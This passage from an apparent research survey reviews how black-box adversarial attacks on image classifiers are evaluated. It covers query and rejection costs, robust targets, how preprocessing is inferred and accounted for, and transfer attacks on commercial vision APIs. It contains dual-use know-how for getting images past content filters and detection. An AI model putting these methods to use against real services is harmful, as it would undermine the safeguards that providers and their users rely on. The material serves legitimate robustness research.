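STROKE and IMPACT use almost the same number of queries, but IMPACT takes about 100 times as long on the local machine. Comparing only query counts would hide this difference. When the classifier answers more slowly, IMPACT takes only a third longer than STROKE. IMPACT is also faster than Patch-RS once each answer takes more than about 0.03 seconds, because it needs roughly half as many queries.

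The success rates are less comparable than the times. STROKE stops adding rectangles when the average covered area across a batch of images reaches 2%, so it can cover more than 2% of a single image.

The model also simplifies the timing. For the Bayes attack, c rises with every query, so the local part of the total is a sum of increasing times instead of q · c. An attacker who works on many images at once can prepare one query while waiting for the answer to another, which makes response time less important. But if a rate limit allows only one query per second, 800 queries take more than 13 minutes however fast the attack and the target are.

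### Queries that trigger a rejection

A service that looks for forbidden content may react differently to different queries. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that an ordinary picture costs the sender very little, and mention that Facebook users could upload 1,000 images to an album at once. A picture that the classifier rejects can lead to a slower service, a suspended account or a ban. They therefore propose a cost with two parts:

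cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Here Q_total is the total number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the classifier rejects, c₀ is the base cost of each query, and c_flagged is the much larger additional cost of a rejection. The two costs vary between services, so Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that evaluators report both query counts and let readers insert their own costs.

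They measured both counts for existing hard-label attacks on a ResNet-50. ImageNet has no forbidden class, so they treated each image's original label as the one that triggers a rejection. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a median perturbation of 10 under the ℓ₂ norm or 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm.

| Norm | Attack | All queries | Rejected queries |
|---|---|---|---|
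| ℓ₂ | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| ℓ₂ | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| ℓ₂ | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| ℓ₂ | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| ℓ∞ | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| ℓ∞ | RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At least half of every attack's queries would have triggered a rejection. Within each norm, the attacks rank in the same order by queries as by rejections, but counting queries, the usual measure, exaggerates some of the differences. The Boundary Attack needs less than half as many queries as OPT but has only 23% fewer rejections, and HopSkipJump needs 11 times as many queries as RayS but has only 7 times as many rejections.

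*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on attacks against machine-learning systems, argues that even a few hundred rejected queries are enough to alert a defender. If so, a service that monitors its users might stop even RayS, which incurs 244 rejections, before it succeeds.

The formula can also understate the effect of monitoring, because it gives every rejection the same weight. If a provider closes an account after 20 rejections, the first 19 may have almost no effect on the attack, while the twentieth ends it. An evaluator could account for this by plotting success rate against the number of rejected queries and reading the curve at 20. A general labelling service with no forbidden classes does not distinguish rejected queries from others, so the total number of queries is again the relevant count.

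## Do the rankings hold in harder settings?

A comparison of attacks also depends on how difficult the task is. If nearly every attack succeeds on nearly every image, the success rates are too close together to show which attack is strongest, which statisticians call a ceiling effect. Suya and colleagues point out that almost all attacks on standard models approach 100% success when ε is large enough. In harder settings, they found larger differences between attacks, and one attack that did best in almost all cases did worse than two others on one target.

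### Ceilings and floors

Djilani and colleagues ran 13 untargeted attacks on two ResNet-50 models, one with standard training and one trained on adversarial images, using 5,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among seven of these attacks, all of which succeed more than 94% of the time on the standard model at the largest budget.

| Target | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
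|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 64.5% to 90.1% | 83.9% to 99.5% | 94.4% to 99.8% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 1.3% to 3.6% | 3.6% to 9.5% | 11.3% to 32.7% |

The seven are DI-FGSM (the basic attack with random resizing and padding), VMI-FGSM, its close relative VNI-FGSM, BASES, GHOST, LGV and TREMBA. GHOST randomly alters the surrogate's internal connections at each step, so that one network stands in for many. LGV retrains the surrogate briefly and attacks many copies saved along the way. TREMBA is a hybrid attack that trains a generator on surrogates and then uses queries to search among the generator's outputs. (An eighth attack, Admix, also exceeds 94%, but two of the paper's tables give different rates for it at 4/255.)

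On the standard target, the gap between the best and worst of the seven shrinks from 25.6 percentage points to 5.4 as ε grows. A test on 100 images could easily miss the smaller gap.

The robust target has the opposite problem at 4/255, a floor effect. All seven attacks fail on more than 96% of the images, and their success rates differ by at most 2.2 percentage points. The gap is wide again at 16/255, but mainly because of TREMBA, which can send about 4,000 queries per image. The other six attacks succeed on between 11.3% and 15.2% of the images.

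### Three ways to make the task harder

An evaluator can make the task harder by requiring a targeted attack, reducing ε or choosing a robust target model. Suya and colleagues recommend including all three settings because each tests a different ability.

A targeted attack has to raise one particular class above all the others, so it tests whether the attacker can steer the image instead of merely damaging it. Smaller budgets and robust targets are easier to understand with the earlier approximation for an attack's effect on the target's margin:

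change in margin ≈ −ε · (2a − 1) · ‖g‖₁

Halving ε halves the effect, so an attack with a small budget needs a higher value of a, which means choosing more of the signs correctly. Robust training makes the target less sensitive to small changes, which reduces ‖g‖₁. It also changes which patterns the target relies on, so a standard surrogate is a worse guide to the correct signs, which lowers a. An attack can cope well with one of these difficulties and badly with another.

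When Suya and colleagues halved ε to 8/255, success rates for untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 fell below 60%. With ε back at 16/255 and an adversarially trained Inception-v3 as the target, the best and worst attacks' success rates were about 30 percentage points apart. SMIMI-FGSM performed well in most settings, but VMI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM beat it on another robust network, IncRes-v2ens. A new attack's results in one hard setting are therefore not enough to predict its rank in another.

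The 30-point gap is too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 images. VMI-FGSM's advantage over SMIMI-FGSM is less certain, because with so few images a lead of less than six points could be due to chance.

Both robust targets come from a 2017 competition, and newer ones seem considerably harder to fool. A gap of 30 points means the best attack fooled the adversarially trained Inception-v3 on at least about 30% of the images. The best pure transfer attack that Djilani and colleagues ran on a robust ResNet-50 from 2020 reached only about 20% at the same ε, even with five times the usual number of iterations. But they built each image on one surrogate network, while Suya and colleagues used four, so the target's age may not explain the whole difference.

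### Which rankings change with ε and the goal?

Zheng and colleagues varied ε over a wider range in their benchmark. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% of the images, and every other score-based attack they tested succeeded on 100%. At 1/255, the best rate was 31%.

They conclude that score-based attacks with surrogates outperform the others at every budget. At 1/255, however, they report the same 31% for MCG, their leading attack with surrogates, and Square Attack, which uses none. The Parsimonious Attack, which also searches without surrogates, reaches 27%. The advantage of surrogates is therefore clear only at budgets between the two extremes, unless the evaluator also compares query counts.

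As the perturbation budget ε increased from 0.01 to 0.08 (roughly 2.6/255 to 20/255), most transfer attacks' success rates rose at about the same pace, so their ranking stayed much the same. Four attacks (FIA, NAA, DRA and IAA) did extremely well with large budgets, but their success rates dropped more than the others' when the budget was small.

Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the kind of perturbation these four attacks make. Most attacks add irregular noise that raises the surrogate's loss in whatever way is easiest. FIA and NAA suppress the features that identify the true class and strengthen unimportant ones, while DRA and IAA move the image away from the typical appearance of its true class. These changes need a larger perturbation budget. With a small budget, the target classified LGV's version of a dam picture as a "groyne", a similar-looking sea wall, but still recognised the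 dam in the versions made by these four attacks. With larger budgets, it classified IAA's version as a "jellyfish" and then a "bubble", and bubble-like shapes were visible in the perturbation. A paper that tests only at 16/255 could therefore rank these attacks above competitors that would beat them at 4/255.

Among transfer attacks built on ResNet-50, the same two attacks led for both untargeted and targeted goals, but some of the order below them changed. SIA, which applies many different transformations to a single image, was the best untargeted attack. The Bayesian Attack, which samples many versions of the surrogate's parameters, was the best targeted one. The difference between them was small, and both were well ahead of the rest under both norms. Among the attacks that improve the optimisation step, PGN was best under the ℓ∞ norm. Under the ℓ₂ norm, variance tuning (the method behind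 VMI-FGSM) was best for untargeted attacks and NI-FGSM for targeted ones. Zheng and colleagues also doubled ε for targeted attacks, which probably kept some success rates from falling close to zero but means that the perturbation budget changed along with the goal.

The choice of test images mattered much less. The attacks kept the same order across five random sets of 1,000 images, each with one image per ImageNet class. Repeating an easy test on new images can therefore make a ranking look reliable even though it would change at a smaller ε.

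Their transfer results are averages over 17 ImageNet targets, only three of which are robust, so a higher average can hide worse results on the robust targets. Suppose a new attack gains 10 points on each of the 14 standard targets and loses 20 on each robust one. Its average rises by 4.7 points, although it is much worse against the targets that are hardest to attack.

Some networks are also harder to fool than others without any special training. In the benchmark's query-based tests, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 were generally harder to fool than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Zheng and colleagues plotted the regions that each network assigns to different classes around a few images. The regions were larger and less fragmented in the networks that were harder to fool, so an attacker has to move an image further to reach another class. But the order depended on the attack. With Sign-OPT and Bandits, Inception-v3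 was sometimes at least as hard to fool as the newer ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16.

### Thirteen attacks against modern defences

Djilani and colleagues argue that researchers have tested black-box attacks mainly against weak defences. They used nine robust ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their resistance to AutoAttack, which is a standard collection of strong attacks. Under AutoAttack, the models' accuracy ranges from 25% for a ResNet-18 to almost 60% for Swin-L, a large transformer. The perturbation budget was 4/255.

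Their most striking example is LGV, which falls from 87.39% on a standard ResNet-50 to 2.17% on a robust model from 2020. That model is a ResNet-18, so the architecture changes along with the training. But the fall is just as large when both targets are ResNet-50, from 90.11% to 1.33%.

LGV also falls from first to tenth among the 11 attacks in that ResNet-50 comparison, but this change of rank is unreliable. A second experiment appears to use the same robust ResNet-50, because BASES and TREMBA have exactly the same success rates in both. In it, LGV reaches 2.92%, second only to TREMBA among the attacks that use surrogates. With 5,000 images, the margin of error for rates near 2% is only about 0.4 points, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain LGV's different ranks. The second experiment includes an attack that did not work with the surrogate from the first, so the surrogate probably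 changed. When success rates are this low, changing the surrogate can move an attack from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top.

TI-FGSM shows a more consistent reversal. This attack blurs the gradient before each step, which produces smoother perturbations, and was designed to evade defences. On the standard ResNet-50 at ε = 16/255, its success rate is 83.5%, and it beats only one of the eight other transfer attacks. On the robust models at the same ε, it has the highest success rate of ten transfer attacks against eight of the nine targets. On the robust ResNet-50, it reaches 17.95%, compared with 15.45% for LGV, the next best.

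Square Attack was the strongest attack on all nine robust models at 4/255. It succeeded on 20.6% of the images for the robust ResNet-18 and 8.7% for Swin-L, where no attack with standard surrogates exceeded 1.3%. It used at most 1,000 queries per image, a quarter of TREMBA's limit. Much of its advantage probably comes from not relying on a surrogate, which may match the target poorly. An attacker who cannot query the target still has to use a transfer attack.

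Giving the other attacks more computation barely helped. Djilani and colleagues quadrupled the budgets of BASES and TREMBA against the robust ResNet-50. BASES stayed below 3%, and TREMBA rose from 3.56% to 5.24%. Five times as many iterations at 16/255 added at most about three percentage points to any transfer attack on this target. So comparing the attacks at equal time instead of equal iterations would not remove the gap between standard and robust targets.

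Even the order of the defences depends on the attack. The leaderboard's second-ranked model combines a robust network with a standard one, and AutoAttack succeeds on it less often than on any of the other eight. But MI-FGSM, a simple transfer attack, using a standard surrogate, succeeds more often on this combined model (2.03%) than on any of the others, including the much weaker ResNet-18 (1.28%). Djilani and colleagues suspect that the combined model's standard network shares weaknesses with the surrogate.

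### Robust surrogates

An attacker can also use the defenders' models as surrogates. Djilani and colleagues repeated their tests with robust surrogates instead of standard ones. For attacks with a single surrogate, they kept the WideResNet-101-2 architecture and changed only the training. The table compares five attacks at 4/255.

| Attack | Standard ResNet-50, standard surrogates | Standard ResNet-50, robust surrogates | Swin-L, standard surrogates | Swin-L, robust surrogates |
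|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.62% | 15.96% | 0.51% | 8.94% |
| GHOST | 49.36% | 17.95% | 0.53% | 8.16% |
| LGV | 87.39% | 81.34% | 1.10% | 1.57% |
| TREMBA | 89.56% | 67.54% | 1.25% | 4.40% |
| BASES | 81.08% | 17.94% | 1.26% | 12.55% |

Using robust surrogates raises the success rate of the BASES attack on Swin-L, the most robust model tested, from 1.26% to 12.55%. Across all attacks and four robust targets, the average gain is 6.49 points in the paper's introduction, 6.42 in its results section and 6.46 in its detailed tables. But on the standard ResNet-50, the same surrogates lower success rates by an average of 35 points.

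The ranking also depends on the surrogates. LGV and TREMBA do much better than MI-FGSM on the standard target with standard surrogates, but MI-FGSM, by far the simplest of the three, does much better than both on Swin-L with robust surrogates.

LGV gains so little because its first stage, which makes copies of the robust surrogate by retraining it, destroys the surrogate's robustness. Djilani and colleagues tested ten of these copies, and AutoAttack fooled them on every image. GHOST's altered copies of the same network kept an average robust accuracy of 51.5%. LGV was therefore attacking ordinary surrogates again, which also fits its 81% success rate on the standard target. The poor result on Swin-L is evidence against this way of retraining, and LGV might do much better if it trained its copies on adversarial images.

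The similarity between one of BASES's surrogates and its target may also account for part of the 12.55%. For attacks that use several surrogates, Djilani and colleagues added a robust Swin-B, a smaller model from the same family and research group as the Swin-L target. BASES leads on Swin-L and on another large model from that group, but GHOST beats it on the robust ResNet-18, which other researchers trained. Surrogates closely related to the targets may have similarly helped BASES in its original tests.

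### Why matching the training helps

Adversarial training stops a network from using many of the fine patterns that an ordinary network uses. An attack on an ordinary surrogate exploits those patterns, and much of its perturbation therefore has no effect on a robust target. An attack on a robust surrogate has to change features that the surrogate still uses after this training, and the target is more likely to rely on the same features.

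Djilani and colleagues tested part of this explanation by comparing gradients on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets were more similar to those of robust surrogates than standard surrogates, even when the robust networks had very different architectures and sizes. Zheng and colleagues tested normally and adversarially trained versions of three architectures and also found that adversarial images transfer better between models with the same kind of training. They attribute this to the models' reliance on the same spatial frequencies, which correspond to coarse shapes or fine detail.

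The margin formula helps explain why success on robust targets stays low even with a matching surrogate. As an invented example, suppose that a standard surrogate gives a = 0.55 on a standard target but only 0.51 on a robust one, whose ‖g‖₁ is a fifth as large. The effect on the robust target is then 25 times smaller. A robust surrogate that brings a back to 0.55 makes the effect five times larger, but it is still only a fifth of the effect on the standard target, because no surrogate can change the target's sensitivity. This fits the pattern in the table, where robust surrogates help a great deal on Swin-L without making it easy to attack.

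An attacker who has only one attempt must guess how the target was trained. If p is the probability that the target resembles Swin-L and not the standard ResNet-50, the two kinds of surrogates give BASES the same expected success rate when

(1 − p) · 81.08 + p · 1.26 = (1 − p) · 17.94 + p · 12.55

which gives p of about 0.85. The attacker should therefore use robust surrogates only if they are at least 85% sure that the target is robust. An attacker who can send even two queries doesn't have to guess, because they can try one image of each kind. A new hybrid attack evaluated on robust targets should have at least this simple method as a baseline.

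Moderately robust surrogates might be a better compromise. Djilani and colleagues cite 2024 research on mild adversarial training, which can smooth a surrogate's loss and make its gradients more similar to the target's. They focused on extremely robust models and left intermediate levels to future work.

### How hard should the test be?

Combining all the difficult conditions can make attacks fail too often to be compared. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, nearly all the targeted attacks fool the robust target on at most three of the 1,000 images. Differences between these attacks are meaningless, even though the setting combines two of the three difficulties that Suya and colleagues recommend.

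Zheng and colleagues found that some images resist every query-based attack or require a huge number of queries, usually because they lie far from the target's decision boundary. Almost any attack succeeds on other images. Neither kind helps show which of two attacks is better, so a useful test needs many images between these extremes. To get them, an evaluator could choose the perturbation budget ε so that an established baseline succeeds on roughly half of the images. The evaluator should choose ε before running the new attack, because otherwise they could pick the value at which it looks best.

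The most informative budget may be unrealistic, though. Attacks on the robust ResNet-50 are easier to tell apart at 16/255 than at 4/255, but a person is also more likely to notice the larger change. Plotting success rate against ε avoids having to choose one budget. The curve would show where success rates are too high or too low to distinguish attacks, and where two attacks swap ranks, as FIA and related attacks do with their competitors.

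Even the strongest attacks also succeed on fewer images when the target is robust. In the tests of Djilani and colleagues, AutoAttack succeeds on only 26% of images with full white-box access to Swin-L. BASES's 12.55% is almost half that rate, while the 0.53% that GHOST reaches with a standard surrogate is about a fiftieth of it. Reporting the white-box rate beside the others would help readers tell whether a low success rate reflects a weak attack or a robust target.

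### Are robust targets realistic?

Djilani and colleagues recommend adversarial training as an effective baseline defence for systems that companies offer online, and argue that attacks should be tested against such defences. But they attacked only research models, so their experiments provide no evidence that companies train classifiers this way.

The early targeted transfer attack on Clarifai succeeded 18% of the time. That rate would be remarkably high against a robust model, which suggests that Clarifai was not using one. But the attack dates from 2018 or earlier and may have used a different ε, and the company's models have probably changed since.

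Companies may have more reason to use adversarial training now. It used to make classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures, but Djilani and colleagues say this is no longer true of very large models trained with extensive data augmentation. However, larger models require more computation for every query a provider answers. The two largest single networks in their tests have nearly 200 million parameters, compared with about 26 million for ResNet-50.

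## Do laboratory success rates carry over to deployed services?

A company's service can also resize, crop or compress an uploaded picture before classifying it. Laboratory tests usually leave out these steps, so the published success rates are probably too high for an attacker who ignores them. An attacker who finds out which steps the service uses can recover some of the lost success, and for certain steps nearly all of it.

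### From the attacker's disk to the model

Suppose an attacker has a JPEG photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. On its way to the service's model, the picture goes through these steps:

1. The attacker's software decodes the file into colour values, and the attack adds its perturbation.
2. The software rounds the result to whole numbers and encodes it as a new file. If this is a JPEG, the encoding also discards some fine detail.
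3. The service decodes the file and shrinks the picture, for example to 256 by 256 pixels.
4. The service cuts out the central 224 by 224 pixels and passes them to the model.

Most laboratory code adds the perturbation after decoding, shrinking and cropping the picture and converting its colour values to floating-point numbers. It then passes the result straight to the model. *Distributed Black-box Attack* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) criticises six earlier papers, including those that introduced NES, SimBA and Square Attack, for errors of this kind.

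This order gives the attacker knowledge that a black-box attacker doesn't have. To perturb the 224 by 224 pixel version, the attacker must know that the model uses this size and how the service produces it. The floating-point numbers also let the attacker test changes that no image file can store. Wu and colleagues add that the Bandits attack, which estimates gradients from scores, sends colour values below 0 or above 255.

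### The same networks behind an API

Wu and colleagues measured the effect by running SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits on local models and through an API, the interface programs use to send images to an online service. They set ε to 0.05 under the ℓ∞ norm and allowed at most 1,000 queries per image.

The API was DeepAPI, which Wu and colleagues built and ran on Microsoft's cloud. It offers the publicly available models VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3. This makes the comparison cleaner, because the same kinds of network can be tested locally and online. But the comparison provides no success rates for commercial services, whose models and training data are unknown. Wu and colleagues queried two of these services, Google Cloud Vision and Imagga, only to measure response times.

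Square Attack succeeded less often through the API than in the laboratory, and it needed more queries. Bandits' success rate fell a lot. SimBA's success rate was about the same in both settings, but it succeeded on only about 5% of the images, so its rate had little room to fall.

Wu and colleagues attribute Square Attack's loss to the larger number of pixels it has to search. Bandits has a further problem when a large picture is shrunk by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel from a few nearby old ones and skips the rest. The gradient at a skipped pixel is zero, so any noise the attack adds there yields no information.

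With 25 pairs of noise patterns, the earlier approximation for NES gives a cosine between the estimated and true gradients of about 0.013 on a 224 by 224 pixel image, but 0.003 on a 1,024 by 1,024 image. The attacker would need about 21 times as many queries per estimate to reach 0.013 on the larger image.

The number of images behind these results is somewhat unclear. Wu and colleagues give 1,000 for this comparison but used only 100 for a later benchmark, because experiments with 100 images took 120 hours on DeepAPI and 1,000 could have taken over 50 days. They published a version of the study at an ICLR workshop in 2025, with the same conclusion that research papers overestimate these attacks.

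### What it costs to ignore the preprocessing

In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) tested hard-label attacks on a ResNet-18 with different preprocessing steps in front of it. The table gives the average ℓ₂ size of the perturbations for untargeted HopSkipJump, where smaller is better for the attacker. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps some pixels and discards the rest, while bilinear and bicubic resizing average several pixels.

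| Preprocessing | Attack ignores it | Attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, nearest-neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |

If an attacker ignores bilinear resizing, the perturbation becomes seven times as large. More queries don't solve the problem. In a test of a targeted attack, the perturbation stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries and never became as small as with an attack that accounted for the preprocessing.

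Most of the loss occurs because the service discards pixels when it resizes the image. If an attack spreads its changes evenly over the image and the service keeps a share s of the pixels, the surviving perturbation has √s times the original ℓ₂ size, so the original perturbation has to be 1/√s times as large to compensate. Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels per side keeps about one pixel in 21, which gives a factor of 4.6. The measured factors for three untargeted and four targeted attacks are between 4.4 and 4.8.

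The sevenfold increase was calculated for the ℓ₂ norm and should not be applied to ℓ∞ attacks. Under the ℓ∞ norm, only the largest change counts, so changes to discarded pixels use up none of the budget, although the results of Wu and colleagues suggest that the attacker still wastes queries on them. The increase also can't be converted directly into a success rate, which depends on how many images have a perturbation below a given limit.

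The attacks' rankings carried over much better than their perturbation sizes. Among the targeted attacks, QEBA (a relative of HopSkipJump that searches fewer dimensions) came first, followed by HopSkipJump, the Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT. This order was the same for every kind of cropping and resizing tested, whether or not the attacks accounted for it. A laboratory comparison can therefore rank these attacks correctly and still greatly overstate how well they all work.

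### Accounting for the preprocessing

The simplest remedy is for the attacker to shrink the photograph to the model's input size before running an ordinary attack on it. The service then leaves the small image unchanged. If the service also crops images, the attacker adds a border for it to remove. This is enough if the attacker is willing to upload a small image.

To get an adversarial version of the full-size photograph, the attacker looks for the smallest change that shrinks to the right result. Sitawarin and colleagues give an exact solution:

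large adversarial picture = large original + M⁺ · (small adversarial picture − small original)

Here M is the matrix that describes the resizing, and M⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, which finds the smallest suitable change. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the attacker has to change only the pixels that the service keeps. With bilinear resizing, some loss is unavoidable. For example, if a pixel in the resized image is the average of four in the original, the smallest change that raises it by 1 is to raise all four by 1, which has an ℓ₂ size of 2. This probably explains why the perturbation in the table falls only to 6.0. The paper's claim that its attacks are again as effective as on the model alone is therefore true for cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing, but too strong for the other two methods.

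Rounding and JPEG compression need a different method because their outputs change in steps. Sitawarin and colleagues apply the preprocessing to the noisy queries before sending them, so that the gradient estimate uses only noise that survives it. With JPEG compression at a quality of 60, this reduced the perturbation that untargeted HopSkipJump needed from 9.2 to 1.5, less than the 3.6 it needed without preprocessing. Compression can therefore help an attacker who knows about it, perhaps because a tiny change can push a value over a rounding threshold.

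Real services combine several steps, and the improvement was much smaller in that setting. The next table gives the perturbation sizes for targeted QEBA. Rounding to 6 bits leaves 64 levels per colour value, instead of the usual 256 at 8 bits.

| Steps | Attack ignores them | Attack accounts for them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | – |
| Resize from 512 to 224, round to 6 bits | 89.8 | 49.0 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 256, crop to 224, round to 8 bits | 122.4 | 97.9 |
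| Resize from 1,024 to 256, crop to 224, JPEG quality 60 | 283.1 | 153.7 |

The third row most resembles an ordinary upload. Accounting for the preprocessing steps reduced the perturbation by only a fifth, leaving it about five times as large as on the bare model. This result doesn't fit Djilani and colleagues' claim that preprocessor-aware attacks "easily overcome such defenses", but the method may not have been the best one for this case. Rounding to 8 bits changes a colour value by at most half a step, so an attacker might do better to bypass the resizing and cropping exactly and ignore the rounding.

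Before *Preprocessors Matter!*, *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022) had proposed a hard-label attack that takes resizing into account. When Sitawarin and colleagues adapted it to combined preprocessing steps, it did slightly or clearly worse than an attack that ignores preprocessing in two of the three cases.

### Finding out what a service does

The attacker still has to know the preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues work it out by testing guesses:

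1. They use about 40 queries to find two pictures that differ by 1/255 at a single pixel but get different labels.
2. They guess a step, such as bilinear resizing to 224 pixels, and change both pictures in a way that this step would erase completely.
3. They send the changed pictures. If the guess is right, both labels stay the same. If it is wrong, at least one label will probably change, because the pictures are so close to the decision boundary.

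Tests on randomly chosen ImageNet models from Hugging Face measured how many queries it takes to identify a model's preprocessing. Hugging Face hosts public models and usually lists their preprocessing, so the answers could be checked. Finding the resizing method took an average of 632 queries when the size could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels, and about 49 when only common sizes were tried. Finding the crop took 52 queries, and finding the JPEG quality took 70.

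Even 632 queries cost less than a dollar at the older Google price, and the attacker needs to do this only once per service. But the method can identify only steps on the attacker's list of guesses, and a commercial provider may use unusual ones.

Preprocessing weakens existing attacks, but it is a poor reason to think a service is safe. Attacks have succeeded on commercial systems. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022), a survey, notes that Ilyas and colleagues successfully attacked Google Cloud Vision, and *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied the Boundary Attack to two Clarifai models. These demonstrations show that such attacks are possible but don't give a reliable success rate.

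### Transfer attacks on four commercial services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran the largest of these tests on commercial services. They sent adversarial images to Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. For object recognition, they started from 200 ImageNet pictures in ten classes and combined nine attacks with different surrogates, which gave 180 settings and 36,000 images.

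They first had to define success, because the services return several labels from a much larger vocabulary than ImageNet's. For each of the ten classes, they listed the labels that count as correct on each service. An image counts as misclassified if no correct label has a confidence above 50% on Google and Amazon, or above 10% on the other two. It counts as matched if the service returns the wrong label that the surrogate had predicted. An image can be both matched and correctly classified.

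| Service | Misclassified | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% |

These rates are averages over all settings with ResNet surrogates, so they estimate the success of an attacker who picks a setting at random. They include pictures that the service would have misclassified anyway, but such mistakes probably explain little of the 23.2% on Google, because the rate on Aliyun is only 6.4% and Mao and colleagues say the four services were similarly accurate on clean pictures. Mao and colleagues warn against using the rates to rank the services, because they chose the labels and thresholds themselves.

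They then checked whether findings from laboratory studies held on the services.

| Laboratory finding | Result on the services |
|---|---|
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Services returned the surrogate's wrong label for 3% to 10% of images |
| VGG surrogates transfer best | No family of surrogates was clearly best |
| Simpler surrogates transfer better | VGG-16 beat both smaller and larger VGG networks by about eight points, while three sizes of ResNet did equally well |
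| A larger ℓ∞ limit greatly improves transfer | Success depended much more on the ℓ₂ size |
| A larger gap between the surrogate's top two raw scores improves transfer | The gap between the two probabilities was a better guide |

The first of these contradictions is weaker than it looks. Mao and colleagues accept whatever wrong label the surrogate predicts rather than choosing one beforehand, and that label may be a class that resembles the true one. They also count a match even when the service also returns the correct label. Their matching rates are therefore not comparable with targeted success rates from the laboratory.

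One laboratory finding that did hold is that FGSM, which takes a single gradient-sign step, transferred better than PGD, which takes many. The ℓ₂ result may explain this, since a single step changes nearly every colour value by the full amount and so has a larger ℓ₂ size under the same ℓ∞ limit. None of the nine attacks uses momentum or input diversity, so this finding doesn't show that FGSM would beat the stronger iterative attacks described earlier.

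Mao and colleagues tested the ℓ₂ explanation with an attack that uses no gradients. It randomly adds or subtracts 0.1 from every colour value, trying up to 1,000 patterns until one fools the surrogate. Google misclassified 39.1% of these images, Baidu 36.7%, Aliyun 25.4% and Amazon 16.5%. The paper's regression implies roughly 30% for FGSM on Google and 14% on Amazon. A change of 0.1 is more than 25/255, so people would be more likely to notice it than the usual 16/255. Even so, if a transfer attack does no better on a service than random noise of the same size, its gradients have not helped there.

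These tests are at least four years old, and the providers have probably replaced their models since. They show that a rule that holds in the laboratory can fail on a real service, but they don't show how often a current attack would succeed against a current service.

### Response times and prices

According to Wu and colleagues, an online service typically takes 0.5 to 2 seconds to answer a query, while a local model on a graphics card answers more than 100 queries per second. Making 10,000 queries for a single image, the usual limit, therefore takes under two minutes in the laboratory but between 1.4 and 5.6 hours on a service, and costs $15 at $1.50 per 1,000 queries. The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues, which uses a median of 2.7 million queries, would take between two weeks and two months on a service.

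An attacker can shorten the wait by sending several queries at once, because many services spread requests over several machines. The gain varies greatly between services. Google Cloud Vision answered one query in 447 milliseconds and 20 simultaneous queries in 1,125 milliseconds, or 56 milliseconds each. Imagga took 1.7 seconds for one query and 22 seconds for 20, which cut the time per query by only about a third. On DeepAPI, attacking several images at once was about five times as fast and did not noticeably change success rates or query counts.

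Speeding up the attack on a single image is harder, because in many attacks each query depends on the previous answer. NES can send all 50 queries for a gradient estimate together, but RayS has to wait for each answer in a binary search before sending the next query. Two attacks with the same query count can therefore take very different amounts of time on the same service. Wu and colleagues modified SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits to test batches of independent changes, which led to earlier successes in their examples.

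### Limits based on the attacker's effort

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues found that real attackers prefer simple methods, a finding that Suya and colleagues cite in favour of equal time limits. Apruzzese and colleagues also call for precise threat models based on cost.

This suggests that an evaluator should start from what an attacker could plausibly spend and derive the query limit from that. If the attacker has B dollars and T seconds for an image, each query costs p dollars, and each answer takes L seconds, then

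query limit = min( B / p, T / L )

An attacker willing to spend $3 and one hour per image can afford 2,000 queries at the older Google price, but has time for only 1,800 if each answer takes two seconds. If the attacker sends 20 queries at once and each takes an average of 56 milliseconds, the budget sets the limit, at 2,000. Both limits are far below the 10,000 or 100,000 queries that many papers allow. Either one would usually rule out the targeted NES attack, which needed a median of 11,550 queries even without preprocessing.

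Effort also includes obtaining surrogate models, working out how the service preprocesses images, and getting the code to run. This work is done only once, so it matters far more to someone attacking one picture than to someone attacking 10,000. An evaluator who counts this work should also test baselines that need little effort, such as adding random noise or cropping the picture differently.

The argument is limited because it rests on what attackers have done so far. Someone who needs to get one particular picture past a filter may spend far more than $3, and published software reduces the effort for later attackers. Tests with large query budgets can still show how a model can fail. But a success rate at 100,000 queries is evidence about an attacker who can pay $150 for one image and, unless the service answers many queries at once, wait at least 14 hours for it.
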